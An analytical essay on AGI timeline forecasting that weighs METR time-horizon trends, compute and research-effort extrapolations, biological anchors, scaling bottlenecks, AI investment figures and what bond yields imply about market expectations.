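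### Whether the growth will continue

METR uses an exponential curve because it fits the data much better than the alternatives it tried, a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date). It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. However, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so we can't predict from a good fit so far when growth will level off.

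It is more useful to ask what caused the fast growth and whether it can last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. Developers can multiply a small budget quickly, but they can't grow a large one much faster than their total spending. Even so, the post infers a median of three years to AGI. The slowdown hadn't appeared in OpenAI's ECI figures by November, but it might still come, particularly if growth in computing power also slows.

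An extrapolation could also be too cautious, because it leaves out a coming jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Laboratories were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs, and he thought this might produce a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

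Greenblatt was right to adjust his forecast, because the larger training runs had happened without producing the jump. The trend was therefore a better guide than the argument for departing from it. Opus 4.6 then passed 8 hours only six months after his deadline. With a doubling time of four months, that is an error of one and a half doublings, so one such miss shouldn't lengthen a forecast very much.

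### From long tasks to AGI

Even if the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 2028, models would still fail about half the tasks of that length, and a firm wouldn't keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Letting the model try again would help only a little. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

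METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and that it expects the same for stricter standards. If so, requiring more reliability delays the forecast date but doesn't change the trend. The delay could be long, though. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a tenth of its 50% horizon, a lag of about 13 months at four months per doubling. With the same slope β, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of around 20 seconds, a lag of almost four years. That figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few tasks to measure 99% reliability and its curve fits very short tasks badly, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the reliability required.

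However, AGI only has to do the work as well as people do, and people fail too. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

Another objection is that METR's tasks are mostly about software, whereas AGI has to do most kinds of cognitive work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found that horizons differed greatly in length but showed similar exponential growth, though the data were less reliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some profession is a hundred times shorter than in software, and both double every four months, the profession will reach any given horizon a little over two years after software does. This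 answers the objection if growth is similar everywhere, which is less certain for work that is hard to score.

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work, even in software. They have clear instructions, need no prior context and come with an automatic test of success. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that an experienced employee may do far more in that time. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

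In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is vague or takes a long time to appear. If so, a growing time horizon on checkable tasks may not be enough to close the gap.

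Data from inside AI companies suggest how large the gap is between performance on benchmarks and on real work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark trend predicts tasks 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon for real work doubled every four months like the benchmark horizon. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October.

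The results for longer tasks are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and that by October they completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. The length of task agents could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Performance on real work does seem to be rising as benchmark performance has, but from a much lower level and at a rate that nobody has measured well.

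A defender of the argument can reply that very long tasks require general ability. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A year-long task has to be one connected project, and completing it requires planning, learning from mistakes and deciding what is worth doing. A model with a true 2,000-hour horizon would therefore have many of the abilities that today's models lack. This is a good point, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, because anyone who expects the horizon to reach 2,000 hours by 2028 is also predicting that models will acquire those abilities by then. Growth on shorter, cleaner tasks is only modest evidence for that prediction.

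The argument can avoid this difficulty if systems with long time horizons only have to lead to AGI by speeding up AI research. That version needs evidence of how much AI helps with that research, which a time horizon doesn't provide.

### How far the trend depends on language models

Every model in METR's series is a language model, but the trend does not come from text prediction alone. GPT-2 and GPT-3, the earliest models in the series, learned only by predicting text, and the trend continued as developers added human feedback and then large amounts of reinforcement learning. The original paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use, and much of this came from the later kinds of training. Someone in 2020 could have been right both to expect the trend to continue and to doubt that text prediction alone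 would be enough.

This gives some support to the view that the trend reflects AI research as a whole, and that researchers will find new methods when old ones stop producing gains. The support is limited because the series begins in 2019 with a model that was already a transformer trained on text. No other approach replaced language models during the series, so we can't use it to estimate how long a replacement would take.

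The capability trend is mainly evidence about how soon AGI would arrive if scaling language models is enough, so a forecast based on the trend alone depends heavily on that condition. The trend might also continue without any sign that the condition is false. For example, METR's time horizon on checkable software tasks could keep doubling until 2030, as forecasters predicted, while models remained too poor at judgement to count as AGI.

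## The argument from growth in computing power and research effort

AI has improved quickly partly because developers use far more computing power each year and employ far more people to find better ways of using it. Some forecasters extrapolate these inputs instead of test scores. They argue that AGI is most likely to arrive while the inputs are growing fastest, and that their current, extremely fast growth can't continue much beyond 2030. Investment contributes to this growth by paying for the chips and the researchers.

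### Why the years to 2030 might be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. He estimated that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, was growing about tenfold a year. Increased computing power and better algorithms each contributed a roughly threefold increase. On this basis he thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

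He considered the decade decisive because much of the growth came from changes that can happen only once. A company can go from spending millions on a training run to spending billions, and chipmakers can replace general-purpose chips with ones designed for AI, but neither can keep making changes that large for long. Once those changes had been made, he expected growth to depend on slower gains, such as ordinary improvements in chips.

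Benjamin Todd develops the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for the careers organization 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. By AGI he means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, a stricter standard than matching people on most of them. He attributes recent progress to four drivers: training larger models on more text, using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, letting them think for longer before answering, and building scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, a memory and a loop of planning and acting. Small gains in reliability matter a lot for agents built this way. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time (0.9^20), but at 99% per step it will succeed 82% of the time.

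All four drivers depend on computing power, researchers or both. Todd estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective every year. Together, these increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. He expects all four drivers to continue until at least 2028.

Like Aschenbrenner, Todd thinks some of the growth comes from shifts that must end. The total computing power for AI grows only about threefold a year, and the amount used for training has grown faster by taking a larger share of it. Reinforcement learning has also gone from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to the majority. Todd concludes that either AGI arrives by around 2030 or progress slows markedly. He very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within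 the next few years and a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, though he says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

### From growth rates to probabilities

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires. A simple way to represent this is to give every tenfold increase in training compute the same chance of being enough, say 10%. (This number and the growth rates below are invented.) If training compute grows fivefold a year, each year brings about 0.7 of a tenfold increase, because log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.7, and so about a 7% chance of AGI. If it grows 1.4 times a year, each year brings about 0.15 of a tenfold increase and a chance of about 1.5%.

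Now suppose that fast growth lasts through 2030 and slow growth follows.

| Period | Growth per year | Tenfold increases in the period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 5 times | 2.8 | 26% |
| 2031–2040 | 1.4 times | 1.5 | 11% |

The four fast years account for more than twice as much of the probability as the ten slow ones. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, a forecaster who reasons this way should expect a long wait. If fivefold growth could somehow continue until 2040, the total probability would be 64% instead of 36%.

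However, the growth rates determine only how the probability is spread over time. Its overall size depends on the 10% chance per tenfold increase, which doesn't come from the argument. Lowering that figure to 2% would reduce the chance of AGI during the same four years of fast growth to 5%, and raising it to 30% would increase the chance to 63%. Someone can therefore accept the claim "AGI by about 2030 or a marked slowdown" and still be almost certain of the slowdown. Todd gets his higher probability partly by extrapolating METR's time horizon and AI companies' revenue, so his forecast isn't independent of the capability trends.

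### Treating research as a series of trials

Tom Davidson tried to estimate the missing number in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe if they knew when AI research had begun and how much effort had gone into it, but nothing about how good AI had become. He called the resulting probabilities "semi-informative priors".

The method treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failed trial is evidence that the chance is low. If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, then after n failures the next one has a chance of:

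1 / (N + n)

For example, suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power is a trial, that the first had a 1 in 10 chance of producing AGI, and that 12 have failed. The next has a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%. At fivefold annual growth, that makes about 3% a year, less than half of what the constant 10% gave. Davidson defined trials in several ways, including as a calendar year and as a 1% increase in all the research effort or computing power so far. When he defined them by research effort or computing power, faster growth meant more trials per year and so an earlier date.

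Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. That is low for a short-horizon forecast, though high for a method that uses so little evidence. The value of N is still a judgement, which he based on how often people have achieved other ambitious research goals. The estimate is best treated as a starting point and adjusted for what AI can now do. That adjustment should raise it considerably, but the increase would come from the capability of today's systems rather than the growth of inputs.

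### Comparing computers with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing power is needed. Her report on "biological anchors" forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It proceeded in three steps:

1. Use biology to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. Most of her guesses started from a network about as powerful as a human brain, and then estimated how much training it would need. A much higher one used all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution.
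2. Project how much effective compute a developer could afford each year, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms.
3. Combine the two to find the probability that enough would be affordable by each date.

As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports, Cotra's answer was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Her median now looks late to most people who forecast AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post, attributes most of the error to her assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data suggest about 200%. She had based her figure mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, and had said she spent less time on it than on any other part of her calculation. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew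 10.7-fold.

In a rough calculation, correcting the growth rate brings AGI forward by about ten years. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If AGI takes 10^35, a trillion times as many, effective compute growing 3.6 times a year would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it would get there in about 12 years, in 2032. The post reports a more careful version of this correction by John Crox, who put recent data into Davidson's 2023 model, which was based on Cotra's, and got AGI in 2030.

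Astral Codex Ten treats this as a considerable success for the method, since correcting one or two numbers brings it into line with current forecasts. But those forecasts may be wrong. The past six years have tested Cotra's assumptions about how fast inputs would grow, but her estimates of how much computing power AGI needs will remain untested until someone builds it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same level of inputs can correspond to different levels of capability, and they recommend that independent researchers stress-test forecasting models of this kind.

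### The dispute over biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, thinks we can learn almost nothing from estimates like Cotra's. A human brain uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

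Yudkowsky argued that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI would take at that level of knowledge. The first is easy to graph, but the second is much harder to measure and we know almost nothing about the third. Cotra included a rate of algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate could represent the discovery of new methods. Her assumption that computing requirements would halve every two to three years implied that methods from before the transformer could match GPT-2 with only about twice the computing power, and that 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times what DeepMind's AlphaGo used. He thought this was a very poor description of the history of AI.

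Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI in the way Cotra's calculation supposed. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* uses her report to set rough limits on reasonable forecasts. It argues that if a brute-force method would work and will be affordable by a certain year, someone will probably have succeeded by then with that method or a cheaper one. Cotra had made the same point, and Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her at length to show that she hadn't assumed modern machine learning would be the method.

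This reply works only if scaling up language models can lead to AGI. Yudkowsky suspected that it can't, and expected a larger version of the GPT design, trained with the methods of 2021, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably work, given enough computing power and a few more decades of innovation. Events since then somewhat support Karnofsky's view. Larger training runs on text have continued to produce better models, and 80,000 Hours describes a larger run as the leading explanation for the unusually strong results of Claude Mythos. But today's models are also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what the 2021 methods could have achieved alone.

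Even if Karnofsky is right, a bound on when AGI will arrive isn't an argument that it will arrive soon. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100, and thought it hard to justify more than 50% by 2036. Yudkowsky, who rejected the method, expected AGI sooner than that. He thought researchers would look for cheaper approaches rather than wait decades for an expensive one to become affordable.

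### What could slow the growth

The claim that growth will slow around 2030 is based on physical limits as well as cost. 80,000 Hours discusses five kinds of limit, and enough money or better AI could ease most of them.

| Input | Why growth may slow | What could ease the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI already takes about half of the most advanced production capacity, so further growth soon requires new factories | Much more spending on factories |
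| Power | AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40% | Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so companies could pay two or three times the price |
| Money | Training runs 100 times larger than those possible in 2028 would require trillions of dollars | Revenue from AI might reach trillions |
| Data | Developers could run out of useful human text | Models can produce new training examples in subjects where a computer can check the answers |
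| Researchers | A workforce that doubles every one to three years eventually exhausts the supply of talent | AI might do some of the research |

Chip production may be the hardest limit to overcome. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes all the leading AI chips, and its factories need lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) from one Dutch company, ASML. Todd says that even with ASML at full capacity, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). He accepts that trillions of dollars in revenue might overcome this limit, since TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years.

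In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. It considered power the tightest limit, followed by chips. Epoch and Todd disagree about which limit matters most, but both think fast growth could continue for several more years.

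Slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress both directly and by limiting researchers' ability to test new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing power, and applied it to OpenAI's projections of its future computing power. In one case, they found that AI would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend would suggest.

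Applied to Todd's numbers, the same proportional rule implies that if annual growth in training compute falls from 4 times to 1.5 times, progress takes 3.4 times as long, since log(4)/log(1.5) = 3.4. A time horizon that doubles every four months would then double every 14 months, and two years' worth of progress would take almost seven. Todd himself estimates that it would take three to five years if only growth in computing power slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slowed dramatically too. The rule assumes that AI doesn't greatly speed up the discovery of algorithms. If it does, progress could continue at the old pace or accelerate even with limited chips.

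Research on where algorithmic gains come from gives another reason to expect the inputs to slow together. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and surveyed other research for the rest. Together, these innovations could explain a gain of less than 100 times. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input in order, at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, and accounting for this raised the explained gain to about 7,000 times.

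Much of the measured algorithmic progress appears only in large training runs, so it is misleading to treat computing power and algorithms as separate trends and multiply them. If training runs stop growing, some of the algorithmic progress will stop too. Most of the gain came from one change of architecture, which also supports Yudkowsky's doubts about a steady rate of progress.

### Whether the argument needs language models

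The argument requires only that more computing power and research lead to better AI, and that this continues until AGI. Neither premise is specific to language models. Davidson's method doesn't depend on what kind of system researchers are trying to build, and Cotra allowed for an entirely different route to AGI.

There is good evidence from outside language models that research effort produces steady gains. Cotra's report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, cites a finding that the computation required to reach a fixed standard in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The report also cites a finding about software that solves a class of optimization problems without neural networks. On the same hardware, its solving time for a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months for 21 years. DeepMind's AlphaZero used computing power to reach superhuman play at Go within days,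 by playing against itself without learning from human games.

But all these examples involve well-defined tasks with a clear measure of success. They show that more computing power and research effort make systems better or more efficient at a known task, but not that they make systems general. Only language models have so far improved across a very wide range of cognitive work as developers added computing power.

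Many approaches can't make good use of more computing power. Yudkowsky gives the example of a competition to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 combined 107 separate models, because there was then no standard way to improve a single model by giving it much more computation. More computing power therefore leads to progress only with certain methods. If language models fail, researchers will have to find another such method, and having more chips doesn't guarantee that they will.

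One objection is that the main constraint is a lack of ideas. 80,000 Hours (2025) cites the AI researcher François Chollet as someone who thinks the current approach is fatally flawed and that AGI requires new ideas, which might take time to discover. If he is right, doubling the number of chips might do very little to bring AGI closer.

Todd answers that more computing power and research effort produce new ideas. Researchers notice when a method is reaching its limits and look for another, and more computing power lets them run more experiments. He says this has recently yielded a new driver of progress every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning or the transformer, about every ten. Work by Gundlach and colleagues gives him some support, since an idea as good as the transformer may not look impressive until someone has enough computing power to test it at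 scale.

The record is weaker evidence for AGI within a few years if AGI needs a fundamental advance. The recent drivers of progress, such as reasoning and scaffolding, all added to language models rather than replacing them. If fundamental advances arrive at random about once every ten years, the chance of at least one in the next four years is only about a third, and it might not be the one that AGI requires. There are many more researchers now than in 2012 or 2017, which should raise that chance, but the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

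The earlier invented numbers illustrate how much the argument might weaken if language models can't lead to AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives each tenfold increase a 10% chance of producing AGI, then lowers that to 3% after learning of this limit. With fivefold annual growth, her probability for 2027–2030 would fall from 26% to 8%. But growth would probably slow as well, because much of the money for new chips comes from language models. If growth fell immediately to 1.4 times a year, her probability would be only 2%.

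That may be too pessimistic, because the existing chips would still work. An approach that had been using a thousandth of them could use a thousand times as many without anyone building more, and at 3% per tenfold increase, this alone would give it about a 9% chance. The argument from inputs can therefore still hold if language models fail, but its strength depends mostly on the 3% figure, and growth in chips and researchers provides very little evidence about what that figure should be.

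## Large investments as evidence of what investors expect

The companies paying for the growth in computing power presumably expect to get their money back, so some people treat the spending as evidence that AGI is near. Their argument assumes that spending on this scale is rational only if AI will soon transform the economy, and that the companies know something about this that outsiders don't. The first assumption is probably false, because the companies could recover their money with AI well short of AGI. The second is partly true, but the companies know most about how much customers will pay for AI over the next few years.

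### What the companies spend and earn

Five American companies account for most of the spending on AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives figures for these companies' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

| Company | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | 2026, forecast ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
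| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Microsoft and Oracle report by fiscal year, and Microsoft's 2026 figure comes from analysts because the company doesn't publish an annual forecast. The 2026 total is about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the companies also spend abroad. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, though no company has issued formal guidance for that year.

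Some of this money pays for offices, ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses rather than AI. Together the companies spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, before the surge. If they still spend that much on things other than AI, AI accounts for roughly $600 billion of the 2026 total.

The leading AI laboratories earn much less than this. Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) at $100 billion by July 2026. The figures for each company are less certain. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for Anthropic's revenue at the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) also relies on unnamed people. Its figure for late September is far above the roughly $40 billion that news reports gave in mid-August.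 Growth that fast would be extraordinary, so the two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing.

### Whether the spending makes sense without AGI

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to make $725 billion of capital investments in 2026, including those unrelated to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). As an illustration, suppose that companies spend that much on AI alone in one year. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it costs $145 billion a year. A 10% return on the initial sum adds about $72 billion, so the investment has to earn about $217 billion a year after running costs.

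That is a little over twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by July. The comparison leaves out the AI that the four companies sell through their own products, which makes the spending look harder to recover than it is. But it also includes revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic need to pay their staff and other costs before any reaches the owners of the data centres. Overall, one year's spending looks recoverable if revenue grows for another year or two at roughly its recent rate.

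Repeated spending is harder to justify. If the companies spent $725 billion every year, by the fifth year they would need to earn nearly $1.1 trillion annually, five times as much as for a single year's spending. To match that, the two laboratories' revenue would have to double about three and a half times from July's level.

Even this might not require AGI. Leaving running costs aside, employers could cover the $217 billion by paying about $2,200 a year for each of 100 million office workers. For a worker who costs $60,000 a year, that is worth paying if AI makes her at least 4% more productive. To cover $1.1 trillion, employers would have to pay $11,000 a year for each worker, and AI would have to make her 18% more productive. Those targets are demanding, but AI could meet them while remaining much worse than people at most jobs.

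Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result with an economic model. In their model, a company adds equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return its investors require. The best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so they can work backwards from the investment to the productivity gain that would justify it. They find that the spending projected through 2027 would be justified if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, which would add a cumulative 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. That is far more than most economists' estimates based on which tasks AI can do, but far less than people usually expect from AGI.

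Their most dramatic scenario adds 58 points by 2030, but the extra growth doesn't follow from the spending alone. They also assume further jumps in productivity, each with a 50% chance per year, which they base on the industry's forecasts and the history of other technologies.

Chips that lose their value in five years have to pay for themselves by about 2031. Companies that buy them must therefore expect large revenues soon, but they need not expect AGI by then, or at all.

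### Whether the companies know more than outsiders

Technology companies have some private information, such as early customer orders and, at several companies, unreleased models. Recent revenue suggests that their optimism about demand was justified. Todd reports that superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion in annual revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

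But a company can correctly predict demand and still be wrong about AGI. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that Wachter and Wachter's result assumes AI companies have accurate expectations about their investments. Investors in the telecommunications boom correctly predicted that internet traffic would grow enormously, but many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt.

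Sarma and colleagues take the spending seriously because of its scale. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that followed rules written by people) received about $500 million over a decade. But Sarma and colleagues also caution that the biggest spenders are often the companies that make the boldest predictions, so their forecasts and budgets aren't independent evidence. One company's budget can also reflect another's expectations. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's chips, so Amazon's budget partly reflects the optimism of two laboratories whose leaders' forecasts are already well known.

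Companies may also spend because they fear that a rival will get there first. The forum post *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that "there will be overbuild" and that "everybody's going to race". If a company gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, but would lose $2 trillion in value if a competitor built it alone, its expected loss is $200 billion. It should therefore be willing to spend $150 billion to remove that risk, and this spending would not show that it thought AGI was likely.

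Finally, Sarma and colleagues note that a few very rich companies hold most of the capital and have few comparably attractive uses for it. A company with worse alternatives will invest in AI even when it expects a lower return. Together, these points suggest that the companies think rapid progress is likely enough to prepare for, but we can't tell from their budgets whether they give AGI a 10% or a 60% chance.

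### What interest rates imply

Bond prices reflect the views of a much wider group of investors. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that if these investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, or if they expect it to make them so much richer that an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

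The standard formula, leaving out uncertainty about growth, is roughly:

r = ρ + p + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 7% a year raises the real rate by 10 percentage points. A 1% annual chance of extinction adds one point.

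Real interest rates over 30- to 50-year horizons were low when Chow and colleagues wrote the post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations still weren't showing up in interest rates.

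Low rates are better evidence against a high probability of AGI than against a modest one. The price of a safe bond depends on how much investors will value a dollar when the bond matures, averaged over the possible futures. If investors assign a probability q to futures in which a dollar is almost worthless to them, because they are either dead or extremely rich, the price falls by a fraction q. The annual yield on a bond that matures in h years then rises by about ln(1/(1 − q))/h. On a 30-year bond, a 50% probability adds 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss, but a 10% probability adds only 0.35 points, which the effects of ordinary economic news could easily obscure.

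The link between growth and interest rates may also be much weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For instance, if growth mostly brought new kinds of products, people might save their money to buy them later. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but the real rate on safe assets rises by only half a percentage point, because the future also becomes riskier and people want safe assets more.

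According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in a model by the economist Caleb Maresca rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go largely to owners of risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to lose wages, so they save more.

### How bond yields respond to new models

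Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how rates change when news about AI arrives, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. In the latest version, from July 2026, they used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, then repeated this with 30 days on each side. They started before the release because outsiders sometimes see a model early. To test whether chance could explain the results, they moved the releases to random dates in the same year 5,000 times.

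Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for the "first general AI system" moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Chow and colleagues' argument implies the opposite, that interest rates should rise on good news about AI progress.

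Under a simple economic model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. The second number is double the first because Andrews and Farboodi set the model's γ parameter at 2. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress had either effect, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible.

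The interpretation has changed more than the finding. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that investors had reduced their expectations of growth, their fear of extinction, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because something about these releases seems to move the price of assets with no direct connection to AI.

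Yields could fall even as expected growth rises if AI makes American government debt safer. Official budget estimates used in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) imply that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government collects $572 billion less but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue much more than spending, and investors would then accept a lower yield. But in that case the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

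Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Since open and closed models use similar technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI rather than to how soon AGI will arrive. Andrews and Farboodi reply that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models, but the dispute is hard to settle with so few releases.

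### How much of the money is a bet on language models

The equipment the companies are buying is mostly a bet on deep learning, and much of it would be useful even if language models never became AGI. AI chips perform the kind of arithmetic that deep learning in general requires, so the same data centres could run a world model or a system that learned by trial and error. An approach that abandoned neural networks might have little use for the chips, but it could still use the buildings and power connections.

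Whether investors get their money back depends much more on language models, because those are what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A large part of the roughly $600 billion that might be spent on AI in 2026 probably depends on language models too, but not all of it, since companies such as Meta also use other kinds of AI to choose which advertisements and videos people see. No company publishes how its spending divides between language models and other AI.

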